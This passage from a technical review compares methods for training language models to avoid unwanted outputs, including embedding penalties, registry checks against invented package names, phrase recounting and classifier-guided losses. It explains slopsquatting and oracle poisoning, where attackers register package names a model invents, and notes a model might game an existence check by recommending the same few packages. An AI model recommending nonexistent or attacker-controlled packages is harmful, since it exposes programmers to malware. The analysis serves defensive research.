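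Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and sentences with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. A developer could therefore penalise any output whose embedding is close to that of a banned sentence. A similarity score applies to the whole output and doesn't identify particular tokens, so it would suit a reward like Lagutin and colleagues' better than the unlikelihood loss. As with that reward, harmless words in the output would be penalised too.

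*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) instead uses sentence embeddings to decide when to intervene during generation. On a small Llama model, it worked equally well on original and paraphrased questions. The paper overstates the case by calling this check paraphrase-invariant by construction. The embedding model learned to place paraphrases close together, but it may not always do so.

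Embeddings can also place sentences with opposite meanings close together. "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" shares almost every word with the false claim it corrects, so a penalty on everything similar to that claim could suppress the correction too.

When the target is rare, even an accurate check can flag mostly harmless text. Suppose a check detects 95% of insults and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences. In 100,000 sentences containing 100 insults, it would flag 95 insults and 999 harmless sentences, so about 91% of the penalised sentences would be harmless. Developers can improve this ratio by training on prompts that often provoke insults, but the model would then learn less about where the penalty should not apply.

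Checking the finished answer can avoid some of these drawbacks, because a second step can compare the answer's meaning with the list and rewrite it only when necessary. Kim and colleagues' system retrieves the listed facts most relevant to the question and draft answer. A small add-on to the model then checks whether the draft reveals any of them, and rewrites it if so. This reduced leaks on indirect questions by 69.2%, far more than the two methods that did not check the answer. The system requires extra computation for every answer, and its retrieval step ranks facts by shared words, so it could miss a draft that reveals a fact in completely different words.

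## Why a list misses outputs that nobody foresaw

A paraphrase gets past a list because the developer listed the same idea in different words. An output can also get past because the developer never thought of the idea. If nobody expects a model to recommend software that does not exist, the list will not include that recommendation in any wording, and adding synonyms for the listed phrases will not help.

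### Invented package names

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, often by typing a single command with the package's name. A language model that writes code sometimes names a package that nobody has published, usually with a plausible name such as "quickplot" for drawing charts. An attacker can register that name and fill the package with malicious code, which then reaches anyone who installs the package the model named. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

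Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. Joseph Spracklen and others had earlier tested 16 older models on the same question sets and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the newer test did about as well as the commercial ones, but none of the five improved on the best older result, 3.59%.

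### Why the list stays incomplete

The first cause is that the class is open-ended. The earlier experiment collected 205,474 different invented names, and asking more questions would have produced others. Combining 20 openings, such as "fast" and "easy", with 500 topics and five endings is enough to make 50,000 plausible names.

Collecting invented names from the model's own answers finds the common ones but misses many rare ones. Suppose a model can invent 1,000 names, each of which appears in one answer out of 10,000. About one answer in ten then contains an invented name. A developer who searches 5,000 answers can expect to find about 393 of the names. Even if training removed all of these without making other invented names more likely, about 6% of answers would still contain one.

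Models also differ in which names they invent. In the earlier experiment, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, so a list compiled from one model would miss most of the names another invents. Churilov found only 104 names that all five newer models invented. The older models invented more names in JavaScript than in Python, while all five newer ones invented more in Python.

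Finally, a list drawn up before training can go out of date, because training changes what the model produces. Pei and colleagues counted how often a model interrupted its own reasoning with words such as "Wait" when answering competition mathematics problems. The original model averaged 3.6 such words per answer. Training it with three different methods produced models that averaged 0.8, 2.2 and 7.5. Pei and colleagues welcome the increase to 7.5, because these words often introduce a correction. But a developer who had listed overused words before training could not have known which of these models the list would apply to.

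Even a phrase that was foreseen and listed has no effect on sequence-level training if the model never generates it, yet it could become common after a later round of training on something else. Replaying stored examples ensures that the phrase appears in training, but the unlikelihood loss hardly affects tokens the model rarely produces, which is why He and Glass searched for inputs that made their listed insults likely.

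### Checking names against a registry

Nobody can list every invented package name, but PyPI has a complete index of the real ones. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) saved a copy of this index and treated any name missing from it as invented. This rule stayed fixed throughout training, but nobody had to predict which names would be invented.

Their method, Adaptive Unlearning, repeats a cycle:

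1. The model answers a programming request. Two follow-up questions ask which packages the code requires and which would be useful for the task.
2. Software looks up each package in the saved index and marks the tokens of its name as valid or invented.
3. Training goes over the marked answers several times, with a different loss for each group of tokens.
4. The model writes new answers. Once a request produces no more invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the cycle continues.

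| Tokens | Loss | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Valid package names | Likelihood | Make real packages more probable |
| Invented package names | Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | Make inventions less probable |
| Everything else | Likelihood, with its own weight | Preserve ordinary code |

The first version applied no loss to the third group, and the model's coding ability deteriorated severely.

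NPO is not the unlikelihood loss. For a token whose probability was p₀ in the original model and is now p, the loss is

log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β controls the strength. With β = 1, it pushes the token's logit down by (1 − p) · p/(p + p₀). An invented name whose first token starts at 0.01 therefore gets a push of 0.495 on that token, compared with 0.01 from unlikelihood. By the time the probability has fallen to 0.001, the NPO push is down to 0.09. This suits rare inventions better, so the results below do not show how well unlikelihood would work in the same cycle.

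### The reduction and its side effects

Spracklen and colleagues tested two DeepSeek coding models. The coding score is the average over four sets of programming problems. Gradient ascent means minimising the log probability of the invented names.

| Model | Training | Invented names | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | None | 21.2% | 67.0 |
| | Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 |
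| | NPO | 14.2% | 66.1 |
| | Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6 |
| 16 billion parameters | None | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| | Gradient ascent | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| | NPO | 17.6% | 76.2 |
| | Adaptive Unlearning | 6.1% | 73.2 |

The reductions are large, but the test was easier than the paper's phrase "unseen prompts" suggests. Training began with 20 requests chosen because they led the model to invent names, and the test used two rewordings of each. The results are good evidence that the training carried over to new wordings of the same tasks, but they provide none about new tasks, where the model might invent different names.

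A model could also improve its score by recommending the same few real packages every time. In one example where the prompt requested a web framework, the invented names "wsgi" and "asgi" almost disappeared, while "uvicorn" and "wsgiref" became nearly certain. Nobody needs to install "wsgiref", because it already comes with Python, but the check only tests whether a name exists.

The smaller model's coding score rose slightly, while the larger model's fell by 4.2 points. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that the training affected the larger model less evenly because that model uses only part of its network for each token, but they did not test this.

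They also describe the change as confined to package names, but their measurements only partly support this. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. For the smaller model it was 1.42 on questions about packages and only 0.08 on code, but 0.99 on general instructions. The coding tests would not reveal what changed in the model's responses to general instructions.

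Renewing the examples seems to have mattered. Training on six rewordings of each request reduced inventions to 3.9%, while training on the original wordings left them at 10.7% in one part of the paper and 12.7% in another. But renewing the answers too often worked poorly. The rate was 13.8% when the model wrote new answers after every training pass, compared with 4.0% when it made 14 passes over each batch. Apparently, the correction lasts only after the model has been trained on the same mistakes several times.

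The results show less clearly how much each loss contributed. On the smaller model, reinforcement alone left 12.1% of names invented and suppression alone left 12.4%, both far worse than the combination. But the combined run used a learning rate five times as high and trained for longer, which could explain part of the gap. On the larger model, suppression alone left 7.1% of names invented but reduced the coding score to 62.0. Rewarding real packages may therefore have helped that model more by protecting its coding ability than by reducing invented names.

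### When the registry is wrong

A saved package index goes out of date. Churilov first used package lists from 2025 and so wrongly classed newer packages as invented. That first check also counted correct code as an error when a package has one name in the registry and another in programs, as with "scikit-image" and "skimage". Checking against the live registries and correcting for such names cut every model's measured rate of invented packages by about a fifth. In training, mistakes like these would penalise a model for good advice.

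Using the current registry creates the opposite problem. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the check will accept it, and Adaptive Unlearning will teach the model to recommend it. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and advise auditing the index first. Such poisoning seems uncommon so far. Churilov found that people registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, though at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware at some point.

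*Names Can Hurt* (2026) gives a much higher figure. It used a classifier to flag suspicious package recommendations from locally run coding models. About half of the 179 flagged recommendations named packages that existed on PyPI, so a simple registry check would have passed them. However, 36 of the flags were for one name, "pil", which is easily confused with the image library Pillow, and another flagged name belongs to a Mozilla project. The classifier flagged packages based on their descriptions and other metadata, so the result does not show that attackers had registered half of the invented names.

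A developer can instead check each package name just before installation. Spracklen and colleagues object that this slows every answer and that the model may replace a rejected name with another invented one. Still, the check can use a current registry and covers names that never appeared in training. Training is most useful when people run the model without such a check.

### Verbal habits found in finished models

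No one would think to ban the phrase "heart hammered ribs" before seeing a model's stories. *Antislop* removed small words such as "against" before counting, and found that Gemma-3-12B used this sequence 1,192 times as often as people did. Finding this required a finished model and samples of its writing. The overused phrases were similar within a family of models but differed between families, so a list made for one developer's models may work poorly for another's.

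Such a search finds only the habits that its prompts bring out. *Antislop* used prompts for fiction, which would not reveal a stock phrase that appears mainly in business letters. Its automatic count also misses longer constructions such as "It's not X, it's Y", which someone had to notice before it could be measured. Some models used that construction 6.3 times as often as people did.

A model trained to avoid one overused phrase may start to overuse another, so developers can count the phrases in its output again after each round of training. *Antislop* measures listed phrases and overall vocabulary, which would not reveal a single newly overused phrase. It therefore remains unclear how many rounds a developer would need.

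Recounting also depends on the human text used for comparison. For phrases, *Antislop* used stories from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, so an expression that is normal in office correspondence could look overused. *Antislop* warns that the method could suppress dialects and minority styles, and recommends that a person review each list.

### Using a classifier to recognise new cases

All the ways of keeping up with new outputs still depend on something that the developer chooses in advance.

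| Method | What stays fixed | New error |
|---|---|---|
| Recounting phrases | The human text and the prompts | Penalises phrases that are merely rare in that text |
| Checking a registry | A saved index | Rejects newer packages, or accepts an attacker's |
| Classifier | Its labelled examples | Repeats the classifier's misjudgements |
| Negative prompt | The instructions and the original model | Penalises harmless words that the prompt makes likelier |

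*DIRECTOR* trains a classifier on acceptable and unacceptable text and builds it into the language model. At each step, the language model gives every token a probability, and the classifier estimates the chance that the token is acceptable. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the final probabilities. Suppose the language model gives "idiot" 0.5, "friend" 0.3 and "stranger" 0.2, and the classifier gives them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The final probabilities are 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36. The classifier can lower the probability of an insult that was not among its training examples if it resembles one that was.

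Each example shows the classifier only one token at each position, so its estimates for all the other tokens may be arbitrary. An extra loss pulls those estimates towards 0.5, which treats unfamiliar words as neutral. Adding this loss raised the share of safe replies to toxic messages from 90.3% to 93.3%, as judged by a separate classifier.

People judged a smaller share of replies safe than the separate classifier did. Out of 150 replies from each model, they judged 107 from *DIRECTOR* (71%) and 54 from the original model (36%) to be safe, compared with the classifier's 90% and 61%. The improvement is clear by both measures, but the classifier seems to miss many replies that people consider unsafe.

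Unlike *DIRECTOR*, the CRINGE loss method of Adolphs and colleagues collects new examples in a loop as the model changes. After a first round of training, the model replies to the original prompts again, a classifier labels the replies, and the labeled replies join the data for a second round. The table compares the methods on Adolphs and colleagues' tests. The F1 columns cover conversations about topics that did and did not appear in training.

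| Training | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions | F1, familiar topics | F1, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 16.8 | 18.5 |
| *DIRECTOR* | 95.2% | 94.7% | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, with new examples | 99.9% | 96.5% | 18.0 | 17.8 |

Replacing unlikelihood with one round of CRINGE raised the safety score by 7.8 percentage points, and the new examples raised it by another 5.4, so more of the gain came from changing the loss.

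The 99.9% partly measures agreement with the classifier, because the same classifier labelled the new examples and scored the test. CRINGE also scored better on a separate toxicity detector, so the model probably became safer, though not necessarily almost perfectly safe. Its replies could also be safe but not sensible. For example, it answered one obscene message by sympathising and then asking about pets.

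On new topics, the extra examples lowered F1 from 18.4 to 17.8, below the score for unlikelihood training. Adolphs and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause, which is plausible because the new replies all answered old prompts. New outputs for old prompts still don't cover situations that nobody thought of. Adaptive Unlearning also rewords its prompts, but the tasks stay the same.

### Asking the model to show its own faults

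Pei and colleagues' Negative Self-Distillation needs neither labels nor a list. The model attempts a mathematics problem, then uses that attempt to write itself an instruction to reason badly. A frozen copy of the original model calculates the probability of each token in the attempt with and without the instruction. If the instruction raises a token's probability, the size of the increase sets the weight of the penalty on that token.

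Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 without the instruction and 0.5 with it. Its weight is 0.3. If the model in training gives the token a probability p, the push on its logit is

0.3 · p(1 − p)/(2 − p)²

At p = 0.2 the push is about 0.015, compared with 0.2 for ordinary unlikelihood. It peaks at an eighth of the weight, when p is two thirds. A second term keeps the model close to the original, and without it training collapsed partway through.

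Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively. Saved instructions written from the model's early solutions worked less well than new ones, which Pei and colleagues attribute to the solutions going out of date. This is further evidence that examples prepared in advance can become outdated during training.

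It is less clear that the method identifies reasoning errors. Adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage worked nearly as well as adding a bad instruction, though the passage contained nothing about how to make a mistake. The method also gave style tokens, on average, 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as tokens that carried the reasoning, though this was an improvement on the ratio of 5.4 for a method that imitates correct solutions.

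The experiments did not cover banned phrases or invented packages. A prompt could ask a model to recommend packages carelessly, but comparing probabilities with and without that prompt would show only which names it made more likely, not which packages exist. If the model already gave an invented name a high probability, the prompt might not change that probability, and the method would then not reduce it.

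### Where a fixed set works well

Fixed sets take little compute, because a list applied to human-written text requires no new generation during training, no classifier and no second copy of the model. Even within Negative Self-Distillation, preparing material in advance cut the time per training step from 68 seconds, when the model wrote new instructions, to 54 seconds with Wikipedia passages.

People can also inspect a list before using it. *Antislop* produces lists in plain text and lets users exempt particular terms, so a reviewer who sees a real place name can delete it. If a classifier wrongly associates a place with toxic language, the developer has no single entry to delete and may not discover the error without testing that name. The 104 nonexistent package names that Churilov found in all five models would make a manageable list, but it would catch only a small part of the nonexistent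 names each model generates.

A fixed rule works especially well when it fully describes the fault, as with verbatim repetition. *DIRECTOR*'s experiments on GPT-2 medium used a score that combines repeated sequences of one to five tokens, where lower is better. The original model scored 74.8, compared with 32.1 after token-level unlikelihood training and 16.3 after sequence-level unlikelihood training. The best version of *DIRECTOR*'s classifier scored 20.5, and blocking repeated three-token sequences during generation gave 21.0. Sequence-level unlikelihood also had the highest word overlap with human text. It checked new text for repetition throughout training, while the classifier learned from repetitions that the original model had produced.
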